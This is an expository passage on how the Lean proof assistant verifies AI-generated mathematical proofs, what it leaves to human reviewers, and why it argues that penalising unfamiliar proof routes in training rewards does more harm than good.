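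### How Lean checks an unfamiliar proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which a user writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or theorems that it has already checked. A user can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean flags the gap, and a finished proof contains no such gaps.

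The first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n. Checking n = 2 and n = 3 proves only those two cases, so Lean still lists the general claim as unproved. Induction proves it for every n. The claim holds for n = 1, and if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Lean's kernel checks proofs without a reference solution, so it would also accept a proof that uses the series formula, or one that cuts a square into L-shaped strips, once someone had turned the picture into precise statements about cells.

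This means a route penalty is not needed to ensure validity. If a check catches every unsound answer and accepts every new method, the penalty can remove only new methods, so it does harm whenever those methods have any value.

Lean comes close to this ideal only for proofs that someone has translated into its language. A proof that relies on a field Lean's library barely covers may be much harder to translate, and a reward for formal proofs would then favour familiar fields. The reward also doesn't make a model look for unusual proofs. In the study of GRPO in formal theorem proving, training mostly reinforced proofs that the model was already likely to write.

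### What Lean leaves to people

Lean verifies the statement the user typed, which may differ from the one the user meant. Suppose someone writes the sum of the first ten odd numbers as the sum of 2i − 1 for i from 0 to 9, since counting in Lean usually starts at 0. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The terms are then 0, 1, 3, ..., 17, and Lean will correctly confirm that they add to 81.

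Research problems can be ambiguous as originally stated. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a formal proof on 4 January 2026, when the problem's wording on the website was vague and Erdős's intended meaning was unclear. Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean, produced another formal proof on 6 January after a further exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro. Lean could check either proof, but people had to decide which statement answered Erdős's question.

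*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system for translating papers into Lean. It addresses part of this problem by giving the system a separate file of target statements, so a reader can compare a few lines with the published theorem instead of reading the whole formal proof, which is 3,988 lines long for the conjecture on primitive sets.

A proof of that length can be certain and still explain very little. Lean can verify that the first ten odd numbers add up to 100 by adding them, which doesn't show why the answer is a square. The proof for problem 728 existed only in Lean until someone wrote an account for human readers. Lichtman described the raw output on primitive sets as "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. The insight about random chains became useful to other mathematicians after people had extracted it.

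### The burden on reviewers

One reasonable objection to letting models choose their own routes is that even a valid new method takes longer to read than a familiar one, and few people can review research mathematics. The review burden can be large. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, after giving it about 4,000 problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results typically need months or even years of expert review.

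Many of these manuscripts remain unverified. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a formal version by then.

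The known problems with the release, however, were volume and mistakes, and a route penalty would address neither. Even the most conventional proof can contain a sign error. An earlier Google DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems had a similar problem. *LeanMarathon* cites its finding that only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct", so reviewers went through about 15 candidates for each one worth keeping. Lean can remove false proofs before anyone reads them, though it would keep a correct proof of a misread question. A penalty for unfamiliar methods would keep false proofs that look conventional, and graders of olympiad proofs already scored some of those too generously.

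Reviewing the primitive-set proof was demanding but quick. Little more than a week after Price posted the model's output, Tao and Lichtman had shortened the proof and could see further uses for it. The problem was prominent and attracted leading specialists, but most of the 722 manuscripts will not receive that much attention. For minor results, reviewers might reasonably prefer a familiar proof to an equally valid new one.

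Even then, a developer can reduce the burden without referring to an expert's route. The reward could require a formal proof with a short statement for people to check, and give extra credit for a clear explanation that cites the known results it uses. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Under such a reward, GPT-5.4 Pro's original text on primitive sets would have lost marks for its poor explanation but not for its choice of process.
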